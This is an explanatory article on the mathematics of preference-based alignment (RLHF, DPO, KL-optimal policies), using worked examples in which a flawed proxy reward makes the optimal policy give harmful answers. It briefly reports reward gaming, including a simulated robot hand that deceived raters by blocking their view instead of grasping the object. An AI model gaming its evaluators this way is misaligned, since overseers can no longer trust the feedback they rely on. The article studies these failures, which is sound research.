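# How much safety do optimality theorems for AI alignment methods provide?

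## What does it mean to call an alignment method provably optimal?

In machine learning, alignment means getting an AI system to behave as the people responsible for it intend. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of this work happens late in training. People or other models judge the model's answers, and developers adjust the model toward the preferred ones. Several methods for this stage come with a mathematical proof that they solve a precisely stated problem in the best possible way, and researchers then call the method optimal, exact or theoretically justified. Yet *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory of large language models, describes current alignment methods as "empirically effective but theoretically fragile". It lists among the field's basic open problems whether anyone can guarantee mathematically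 that a model will not behave harmfully. Both claims can be true because the proofs concern only the stated problem, which is narrower than whether a model will behave harmfully.

### Policies, comparisons and rewards

A model receives text, called a prompt, and returns text, called a response. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response and samples one. The model, viewed as a rule for assigning these probabilities, is called a *policy*, π, and π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. The *reference model*, π₀, is the policy before preference training. It has usually already learned to predict text from a large body of writing and then to imitate good example answers.

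Suppose a user asks which painkiller is safe to take with a blood thinner. To keep the example simple, assume the model has only two possible responses. Response A explains the bleeding risk and sends the user to a pharmacist. Response B confidently names a drug and leaves out the risk. The reference model gives each response a probability of 0.5.

Developers could ask people to grade such responses on a scale, but comparisons are easier. As Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out, a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still know which of two answers is better. To get from comparisons to numbers, most methods rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It is the assumption that each response has a score, its reward, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

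P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Rewards of 101 and 100 give the same prediction as rewards of 1 and 0, so comparisons don't show whether a response is good in absolute terms, and a bad response can be clearly preferred to a worse one.

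The *true reward*, r, is the score that would rank responses as the intended standard does. Nobody observes it directly, so developers use a *proxy reward*, r̂, which they learn from data or write by hand.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces in two stages. First, developers fit a reward model, usually another neural network, to the comparisons. They adjust it until the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to its scores, makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Then the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored well.

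### The objective

If the second stage pursued reward alone, quality would suffer. The policy could wander off to strange responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or collapse onto a few that score well. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference model, and they measure the movement by the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback-Leibler). For one prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

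where the sum runs over all responses. Say that training moves the painkiller model from an even split to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A policy identical to the reference model has a divergence of zero. The order of the two policies matters: with their places exchanged, the same pair gives 0.51. And if a policy gives any probability at all to a response that the reference model rules out completely, the divergence is infinite.

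The *KL-regularised objective* is the expected reward minus β times this divergence, averaged over prompts:

J(π) = E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The number β determines how strongly the objective penalizes movement. Let the proxy reward be 1 for A and 0 for B, and let β be 0.5. Four possible policies then score as follows.

| Probability of A / B | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) | Objective |
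|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 (reference model) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.717 |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.716 |
| 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.653 |

The best split, to two decimals, is 0.88 to 0.12. This is the *KL-optimal policy*, the unique policy that maximises the objective for a given reward. A closed formula gives this policy by reweighting the reference model's probabilities. The policy still returns the worse response, B, about one time in eight, because at this penalty strength, removing B altogether would increase the KL penalty more than the expected reward.

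### Three kinds of guarantee

The simplest guarantee is *exact optimality*, which means that a particular policy maximises a particular objective. A much-cited example is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write that the objective of existing RLHF methods "can be optimized exactly with a simple binary cross-entropy objective", the standard loss for learning yes-or-no labels, and that their way of writing the reward "allows for the exact recovery of the optimal policy". "Exact" describes the relation between a training loss and the objective J. The policy is optimal for a reward consistent with the comparisons, assuming that raters choose as the Bradley-Terry model (or a generalisation of it to longer rankings) predicts,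 and the guarantee does not mention harm.

Reversing the raters' preference in the painkiller example shows what this leaves out. If the raters preferred B because it sounded confident, the proxy reward would be 1 for B and 0 for A. The same theorem would still hold, but the policy it proves optimal would omit the bleeding risk 88% of the time.

A *finite-sample bound* limits, with high probability, the shortfall of a policy learned from a given number of observations. The shortfall is J(π⋆) − J(π), the gap in the objective between the optimal policy π⋆ and the policy π that the method returns. In the table, if the proxy reward is treated as the true reward, the reference model has a shortfall of 0.217 and the 0.90/0.10 policy has one of about 0.001. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, prove such a bound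 for a method that averages the observed rewards of each response, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, and computes the KL-optimal policy for the result. Let S be the number of prompts, A the number of possible responses, n the number of observations, and C the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any response (1.76 in the example, from 0.5 to 0.88). Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most SAC/(βn) when the penalty is strong enough for the amount of data, and √(SAC/n) when it is weak. Quadrupling the data therefore cuts the first bound to a quarter but the second only to a half.

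Here J contains the true reward, so a bound of this type establishes more than an optimality theorem does. It does so because Ji and colleagues assume that every observation is the true reward plus random noise that averages out. They also work with a finite table of prompts and responses with numerical scores, which is much simpler than comparisons between free texts.

*Constraint satisfaction* is a guarantee that some quantity stays under a limit. The quantity is usually the expected score from a *cost model*, which developers train like a reward model but on separate judgements of harmfulness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) formulates the problem as maximising the KL-regularised objective, subject to an expected cost no higher than a threshold. Stating the constraint does not ensure that a trained model meets it, so Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues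 (2025) add a test in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train a candidate model on part of the data, score it on the rest, and compute an upper confidence limit for its average cost. If that limit is too high, the procedure returns no model. They prove that the probability of returning a model over the threshold is at most δ, which the user chooses.

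A policy can meet some of these guarantees and fail others. The 0.88/0.12 policy is exactly optimal for its reward, and its shortfall is zero up to rounding. But if response B has a cost of 1, response A has a cost of 0, and the limit is 0.05, the same policy exceeds the limit because its expected cost is 0.12. A model can also pass the test of Chittepu and colleagues while falling far short of the optimum, because the test examines the candidate itself, however well or badly the optimisation went. The test applies a limit to the cost model's scores, which may or may not track harm.

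### From intention to behaviour

*Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates the task the designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does. For preference training, it is useful to distinguish seven linked stages: the intended standard, the raters' judgements, the collected comparisons, the learned reward, the optimum of the objective, the trained model, and the model's behaviour in use.

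An optimality theorem covers the link between the learned reward and the optimum. Once r̂, π₀ and β are fixed, the KL-optimal policy follows mathematically, and no experiment could overturn it. The other five links may also hold, but they need other kinds of evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language model evaluations go wrong, notes that when a proxy improves, the real target may improve, stay the same or get worse, depending on the data, the objective and the evaluation prompts. It concludes that divergence between the two should be measured in each case.

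**Intended standard to raters' judgements.** What counts as an error in this step depends on what the raters are meant to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to judge, and then the designers may overrule them freely. They may supply evidence about some fact, such as whether a statement is true or whether a community would find it offensive. Or they may have authority as a representative sample of the public, so that their verdict partly determines the right answer. In the first two roles they are *proxy raters*, whose judgements stand in for the designers' views or the facts and can differ from them.

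Human raters sometimes miss failures. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a simulated robot hand trained on ratings of flat images of a three-dimensional scene. It learned to place itself in the raters' line of sight to an object instead of reaching for it, and the raters could not tell the difference. They also cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time to check machine-written summaries overlooked more than half of the critical errors. They think better practice can reduce careless mistakes, but they consider it a fundamental problem for RLHF that hard tasks are difficult to judge and that fluent answers easily mislead people.

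**Judgements to comparisons.** Developers choose which pairs to show, whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Zhao notes that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach coarse habits of refusal and format but very little about subtle truthfulness. If the two responses are nearly alike, the labels become noisy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that raters' standards drift over time and that some questions have no single right preference, as when one user wants the detailed answer that another finds too long. Some recorded choices may express no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent raters from existing data flipped the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A data-cleaning decision that few people outside a project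 would hear about can thus change what the data teach.

**Comparisons to learned reward.** Even faithful comparisons are finite, so the reward model has to generalize from them. It may also be unable to represent the raters' preferences correctly, for instance because their choices do not follow any single score. This is *misspecification*, and more data does not fix it. Zhao gives the example of raters who prefer longer answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications. A reward model may learn to reward length itself, and a policy trained on it then pads its answers. Generalizing gets harder as training proceeds, because the policy moves toward responses unlike those the raters compared. *Coverage* is how well the comparisons represent the responses that the trained policy would give. It depends on the policy as well as the data, so a reward model that was accurate when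 developers tested it can become inaccurate when it is used to train the policy.

No one can list every possible response to a prompt, so developers approach the optimum by making many small adjustments to a network, and they may stop short of it. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, on a task of writing positive film reviews, where a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Both methods have the same objective, but DPO obtained more reward for the same divergence, even when PPO had access to the classifier's own scores. If both had reached the optimum, their results would have matched, so methods that share an optimum in theory can still produce different trained models.

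**Trained model to behaviour in use.** Each of the three guarantees concerns an average over some distribution of prompts, but users may send prompts from a different distribution. Chittepu and colleagues state that their safety guarantee assumes the same distribution in deployment as in training, and that it can weaken when harmful prompts become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection. Zhao gives a short impossibility argument for prompts that training never covers. Suppose two intended standards agree on every training prompt but disagree on some kind of prompt that occurs only in use. Both produce the same training data, so any method that uses only those data returns the same policy for both, and that policy is wrong under at least one of them.

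## What does the optimality theorem prove?

For a proxy reward r̂, a reference model π₀ and a penalty strength β, the optimality theorem gives the KL-optimal policy for a prompt x as

π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β).

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the painkiller example, where β is 0.5, response A gets 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.69 and response B gets 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.5. The total is 4.19, so the probability of A is 3.69/4.19 ≈ 0.88, which matches the best policy in the earlier table.

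### The proof

The objective averages over prompts, and a policy can treat each prompt separately, so it is enough to solve the problem for one prompt. Leaving x out of the notation, the objective is a single sum over responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r̂(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]

The reward r̂(y) equals β ln exp(r̂(y)/β), which allows it to move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β))]

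This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator add up to Z instead of 1. By the definition of π⋆, each of them equals Z · π⋆(y). Substituting that and taking Z out of the sum gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆).

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This is Gibbs' inequality, which follows from ln t ≤ t − 1. So J reaches its maximum, β ln Z, only at π⋆.

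*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the proof in this compact form. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that it needs no calculus or theory of convex functions. *EXACT* (2026) instead uses the textbook method, which sets derivatives to zero with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and derives uniqueness from the strict concavity of the objective.

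The last line of the proof also shows that every other policy π has a shortfall of β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). In the painkiller example, the reference model's divergence from the optimum is 0.434 nats, and multiplying it by β = 0.5 gives the shortfall of 0.217 found earlier.

The theorem has few premises. The penalty β must be positive and Z must be finite, which is automatic when the set of responses is finite or the reward has an upper limit. The maximum is over all policies, including ones that a particular neural network may be unable to represent. r̂ can be any function that assigns a number to each response, and Rafailov and colleagues begin their derivation with the words "under any reward function". No step of the proof depends on where the numbers came from, so the proof is not evidence that they are good ones.

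Dymetman notes that physicists know π⋆ as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, with energy in place of reward. Todorov and Kappen derived the same form in control theory in the 2000s, and Ziebart did so for reinforcement learning in 2010. Researchers who train language models then largely rediscovered it.

### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose the model can answer the painkiller question in three ways. The useful answer explains the bleeding risk. The evasive answer only recommends seeing a doctor. The harmful answer is a polished dosing guide for a drug that is dangerous to combine with blood thinners. The reference model gives these answers with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and −3, but the raters liked the polish, so their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 3. The proxy reward matches the true reward except on the harmful answer, which it badly overrates and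 which the reference model almost never gives.

| Policy | Useful | Evasive | Harmful | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 69.5% | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 73.4% | 17.6% | 9.0% | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 50.1% | 4.4% | 45.5% | 1.87 | −0.87 | 1.55 |
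| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 3.00 | −3.00 | 4.61 |

Every row below the first is an exact optimum. At β = 2 the policy scores slightly higher than the reference model on the true reward, because the gain from fewer evasive answers outweighs the extra harm. At β = 1 it scores lower than the reference model, and at β = 0.5 nearly half of its answers are harmful. Correcting the harmful answer's proxy score to −3 would lower that answer's probability at β = 1 from 9.0% to 0.02% with the same formula. A later section discusses when errors in a reward do this much damage and when they do little.

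Comparing two answers shows where the growth comes from. Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

π⋆(a)/π⋆(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp([r̂(a) − r̂(b)]/β)

The reference model assigns the harmful answer one sixtieth of the probability of the useful one, and the proxy reward is 2 higher for the harmful answer. At β = 1 the exponential factor is e², or about 7, so the harmful answer is still much less likely. At β = 0.5 the factor is e⁴, or about 55, so the two answers are almost equally likely. They become equally likely at β ≈ 0.49. Halving the penalty squares the factor, so a developer who lowers β in even steps may see little change at first and then a large one.

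If two answers have equal rewards, the factor is 1 and they keep the reference model's ratio at any β. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, use this property to explain why the ideal optimum does not favour common correct solutions over rare ones any more than the reference model does. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, because the constant cancels. This is convenient because comparisons do not determine the constant. Doubling all the rewards, however, has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the reward is known.

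In the formula, every exponential factor approaches 1 as β grows, so the optimum approaches the reference model. As β shrinks toward zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response, provided the reference model gives it some probability. A response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero for every positive β.

### What Z measures, and a cap in place of a penalty

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) write Z as the average of exp(r̂/β) over responses sampled from the reference model. The best achievable value of the objective, β ln Z, therefore depends only on the reference model, the reward and β. In the three-answer example at β = 1, Z is 2.22 and the best value is 0.80. For real text, the average covers an enormous number of possible responses, and a rare one with a high score can dominate it. Rafailov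 and colleagues say that estimating Z takes a lot of computation, which is one reason developers train toward the optimum instead of computing it from the formula.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the optimum raises the expected reward by exactly β · [KL(π⋆ ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π⋆)]. At β = 1 in the example, the two divergences are 0.21 and 0.17, and the proxy reward rises from 0.63 to 1.01. Neither divergence can be negative, so the optimum never lowers the reward it optimises. In this example it optimises the proxy reward, and the true reward falls.

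Some developers cap the divergence instead of penalising it, maximising expected reward subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ ε. This produces the same family of policies. If π⋆ is optimal for some β and has a divergence of k, it is also optimal under a cap of k, because any policy with a higher reward and a divergence of k or less would have a higher value of J. For the converse, Monteiro Paes and colleagues appeal to strong duality, a standard result for convex problems like this one, in which β is the multiplier of the cap. Varying β therefore gives the highest reward available at each level of divergence.

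In the example, a cap of 0.21 nats produces the β = 1 policy and a cap of 1.55 nats produces the β = 0.5 policy. A cap of 4.61 nats or more has no effect, because a policy that always gives the harmful answer has a divergence of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.61 nats. With many prompts, a single β corresponds to a cap on the average divergence, so the policy can move very far from the reference model on a few prompts if it stays near it on the rest.

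### Every policy is optimal for something

The formula also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r̂(x, y) = β ln[π⋆(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x),

and since the last term does not depend on the response, it can be dropped. Take any policy that gives some probability to every response the reference model can produce. This equation supplies a reward for which that policy is the exact optimum. A policy that gives the harmful answer 90% of the time and the other two 5% each is KL-optimal at β = 1 for rewards of −2.48 (useful), −2.05 (evasive) and 4.50 (harmful). Rafailov and colleagues put this inversion to constructive use in DPO. For safety it has an awkward consequence: if a developer reports that a model is KL-optimal and does not name the reward, the report excludes almost no behaviour.

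### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the formula for π⋆ a second interpretation, as a Bayesian update. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by how well each possibility accounts for some evidence, then rescales the result to get a posterior. In the formula, the reference model is the prior, exp(r̂/β) is the evidence, and π⋆ is the posterior.

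Each response can be treated as either acceptable or not. If the rewards are shifted so that none is above zero, exp(r̂(y)) can serve as the probability that response y is acceptable. For example, if the reward were the log probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimum at β = 1 would be the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

The same idea can be implemented as a sampling procedure. Subtracting 3 from each proxy reward in the three-answer example leaves −2, −3 and 0. The procedure samples an answer from the reference model, keeps it with probability exp(r̂/β), where r̂ is the reduced reward, and otherwise discards it and tries again. At β = 1, it keeps 14% of the useful answers, 5% of the evasive ones and all of the harmful ones. About 11% of all samples are kept, and 9.0% of those are harmful, as in the table. At β = 0.5, each acceptance probability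 is squared, as though the evaluator had to approve the answer twice, independently. Only 2.2% of samples are kept, and 45.5% of those are harmful. Lowering β therefore means treating the reward as stronger evidence without having collected any more evidence.

Korbak and colleagues argue that this reading explains the penalty better than the reinforcement-learning one. They object that, without the penalty, a model collapses onto the top-scoring responses even when the reward is perfect, whereas a language model should produce varied text and express uncertainty. In Bayesian terms, developers can fail either by defining the wrong posterior or by approximating the right one badly. An optimality theorem helps to diagnose a bad approximation because it identifies the posterior exactly, but the failure in the three-answer example is a wrongly defined posterior.

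The term "Bayesian posterior" can mislead here, because it usually means what someone should believe after seeing evidence. In this case it means a distribution over responses, which does not represent uncertainty about whether the reward is right. The update is correct only if the scores are evidence of acceptability. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. They also concede that it does not yet explain why expected reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly with the square root of the divergence from the reference model.

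### From one response to many steps

A language model writes a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each token is a separate choice, whereas the discussion so far has treated the whole response as a single choice. The result is the same either way, because once the model has chosen a token, the next state is the old text with that token added. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that if later steps count as much as earlier ones, penalising divergence at each step is equivalent to penalising it once over the whole sequence. Under that condition, the formula for complete responses and a token-by-token solution describe the same policy.

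An agent that browses the web or repairs software acts over many steps, and it also receives results that it does not control. The solution then becomes a recursion over values. Let s be the current state, a an action and s′ the next state:

Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = β ln Σ π₀(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)

π⋆(a|s) = π₀(a|s) · exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/β)

The proof starts at the last step and works backwards, repeating the one-step argument. The last step has no future, so the theorem applies directly, and its maximum, β ln Z, is V, the value of being in a given state. Adding the expected V to the reward for each action at the step before gives Q, the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. That step is then another one-step problem, with Q in place of the reward. Both Q and V are net of future penalties. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) uses this backward induction for web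 agents, and *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same values for agents that learn by imitation.

When there are chance events, skipping the recursion and applying the original formula to whole episodes gives the wrong policy. This method multiplies the probability of each episode by the exponential of its total reward divided by β. Suppose an agent has to repair a database. A careful repair always works and earns a reward of 1. A quick, untested repair earns 4 if it works, which happens one time in ten, and 0 if it fails. The reference model picks each half the time, and β is 0.5. The quick repair has an expected reward of 0.4, so the recursion gives it a probability of 23%, while reweighting whole episodes gives it 98%.

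This happens because reweighting episodes changes the probability of lucky outcomes as well as the agent's choices. Under the reweighted distribution, the quick repair succeeds 99.7% of the time, but its real chance of success is still 10%, however often the agent tries it. A policy that follows the 98% figure therefore earns an average reward of 0.41, compared with 0.86 for the policy from the recursion. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes this as assuming an unrealistic degree of control over the environment, and warns that the resulting policies take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward. Its remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and vary only the agent's choices, which leads to the recursion above. The same problem arises in conversations, because the model doesn't control the user's next message.

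The proof's identity is also true when the environment is held fixed. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) states it for agents whose later rewards count for less. The shortfall of a policy is β times the KL divergence between the distribution of its episodes and that of the optimal policy's episodes. Liu also shows that the episode-reweighting version would be nearly impossible to learn. In his "jackpot" example, an action has either a minute chance of leading to a lasting reward or no chance at all. In one setting that his theorem covers, the minute chance is about one in nine million. The reweighted policy's probability of taking the action differs by at least 0.9 between the two cases, but no method can reliably tell which case holds from fewer than about three million samples of each action. The policy from the recursion differs by less than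 one part in a million between the two cases.

Even so, an agent has to know or estimate how its environment behaves before it can compute the expected value of the next state. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats mathematical work with external tools as relatively easy, because the transitions are deterministic, and unknown random transitions as the hardest case. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) criticises the popular framing of reinforcement learning as inference, which it takes from Levine, and offers a modified version for an agent that starts out uncertain about its environment and learns from what it observes. Such an agent can compute the wrong policy even with a correct reward, because a mistaken estimate of the odds can also favour the quick repair.

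## When does DPO reach the same optimum as RLHF?

DPO merges the two stages of RLHF by using the optimality formula backwards, so that the policy itself supplies the reward.

### Deriving the loss

For a policy π that developers are training, the backwards formula gives the reward

r̂(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Let w be the response that a rater preferred and l the one that the rater rejected. Leaving out x, the difference is

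u = r̂(w) − r̂(l) = β ln[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β ln[π(l)/π₀(l)].

The term β ln Z(x) cancels in the subtraction because Z sums over all responses to the prompt, so it has the same value for w and l. This makes the method practical, since computing u requires only the probabilities that two models assign to two responses.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater prefers w with probability σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The DPO loss is the average of −ln σ(u) over the comparisons. RLHF fits its reward model the same way, but in DPO the policy's own probabilities define the reward.

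In the two-answer painkiller example, with β at 0.5 and an even reference model, raters choose A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time, and the data include both kinds of label. If u is the margin of A over B, the expected loss is −0.73 ln σ(u) − 0.27 ln σ(−u). It is lowest where σ(u) = 0.73, so u is 1, the log-odds of A are 2 and the probability of A is 88%, which is also the RLHF optimum. The labels that favour B keep DPO from raising the probability of A further. The loss is 0.582 at the optimum, compared with 0.693 for the reference model and 0.714 for a policy that gives A 99% of the time.

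Each DPO training step raises the log-probability of w and lowers that of l, with a weight of σ(−u), which is large when the policy's implied reward ranks the pair wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the language model could degenerate.

### What the proof assumes

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO's way of writing the reward loses no generality. For any reward, some policy implies the same reward up to a constant for each prompt. To conclude that DPO ends at the KL-optimal policy for the true reward, one needs four premises:

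- Raters choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.
- The policies that the network can represent include the KL-optimal one.
- The comparisons connect all the relevant responses to a prompt, directly or through a chain of pairs.
- Training minimises the loss exactly, on enough data for the recorded frequencies to match the true ones. (A later section covers how much data that takes.)

DPO and RLHF can reach the same optimum even when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, as Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) note in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The Bradley-Terry premise matters more for what that optimum means. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A, which can happen when raters disagree. No set of scores predicts these choices. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting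 scores are equal and both methods return the reference model, but there is no true reward for which that model is optimal.

### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose a user asks for help with something dangerous. The reference model gives a courteous refusal 40% of the time, a curt refusal 40% of the time, and the requested help 20% of the time. Raters compare only the two refusals. They favour the courteous one by a reward difference of 1, and β is 0.5. Any policy that makes the courteous refusal 7.4 times as probable as the curt one then minimises the DPO loss, however often it gives the dangerous help. One such policy gives the courteous refusal 70.5% of the time, the curt refusal 9.5%, and the help 20%. Another gives them 29.6%, 4% and 66.4% of the time, so it provides the dangerous help in about two thirds of cases.

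RLHF has no comparisons involving the dangerous help either, so its reward model has to extrapolate a score for it. But RLHF applies the KL penalty to responses the policy produces, so a large move toward the dangerous help is penalized even when nobody has rated it. In DPO, the penalty acts only through the compared pairs.

In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, developers sample both responses in each pair from the reference model, which helps with coverage. Rafailov and colleagues also want developers to be able to reuse public comparisons, which often contain other models' responses. If the model that wrote those responses is unavailable, they recommend first training a reference model on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

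In the second policy above, the probability of the courteous refusal fell from 40% to about 30% even though it won its comparisons. Researchers call it *likelihood displacement* when training on a comparison lowers the probability of the preferred response. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that displacement can be catastrophic. When the researchers trained a language model to refuse unsafe prompts, probability moved from the preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning, and the model became less safe. They trace the problem to pairs of similar responses. A network represents similar texts in similar ways, so an update that lowers the probability of one refusal tends to lower the other's too, and the lost probability shifts to other responses. They derive a score for this similarity from the network's internal representations, and filtering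 out high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of safety in their experiments.

A preferred response can also lose probability at the exact optimum. In the earlier three-answer example, the useful answer had a higher proxy reward than the evasive one but lost probability at β = 0.5 because the harmful answer's reward was higher still. A developer who sees preferred responses losing probability therefore needs to check which responses are gaining it and whether any comparison supports those gains.

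### A network that cannot represent the optimum

A language model has billions of parameters, but there are far more possible prompt-response pairs. Changing one probability therefore changes others, and the model may be unable to represent the KL-optimal policy. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyzes what DPO does in this case.

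Every policy that the network can represent implies a reward, β ln(π/π₀), and together these rewards form a limited set. If the true reward is in the set, up to a constant for each prompt, DPO finds it. Otherwise, DPO picks the reward in the set that minimises

Σ n(a, b) · KL(true choice probabilities for a and b ‖ predicted ones),

where the sum runs over pairs of responses and n(a, b) is the number of times the data compare a with b. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a weighted projection of the true reward onto the set. The counts have no effect on the optimum when the network can represent every policy, provided that the compared pairs stay connected. With a limited network, they help to determine which policy DPO returns.

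Their example has three responses, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a reference model that gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so it can raise the probability of response 1 relative to response 3 only by lowering that of response 2. Of every 60 comparisons, 50 are between responses 1 and 3, and each of the other pairs gets 5. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with no sampling error. Most of the data correctly show that response 1 is better than response 3, so DPO makes θ positive.

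| Policy | θ | Response 1 (reward 1) | Response 2 (reward 2) | Response 3 (reward 0) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly comparisons of 1 and 3 | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, either mix of pairs | −0.50 | 19% | 51% | 30% | 1.20 |
| Best value of θ for J at β = 1 | −1.00 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

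With the lopsided data, the best response becomes the least likely, and the expected reward falls below the reference model's. More data of the same kind would not help. A better training algorithm would not help either, because this policy is the exact minimum of the DPO loss. Every response starts with a third of the probability and every pair appears in the data, so poor coverage is not the cause.

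RLHF avoids this failure if its reward model is flexible enough. A reward model with a separate score for each response recovers 1, 2 and 0 from either mix of pairs. RLHF then maximises J over θ. Since θ = 0 is always available and has zero divergence, the result cannot have a lower expected reward than the reference model. Gopalan and colleagues assume in this comparison that the first stage learns the reward accurately. In practice, the reward model is often about as large as the policy and is also limited in what it can represent.

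Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to the implied reward of each response in the data. The offsets, rather than θ, can then account for a preference that the policy cannot represent. A penalty keeps the offsets to changes in reward that would not alter the RLHF solution. Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO comes as close as desired to that solution when β is large enough, but the proof relies on an approximation that is accurate only near the reference model. Their published figures for the example are consistent with β = 1, where AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only half as far as it should, −0.50 instead of −1.00.

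It is harder to say how much this matters for real language models. Gopalan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. The original model answered 25.4% correctly. After training on UltraFeedback, a general collection of comparisons, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered its score in some subjects, including history, from 38.1% to 32.6%. After training on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, the model scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

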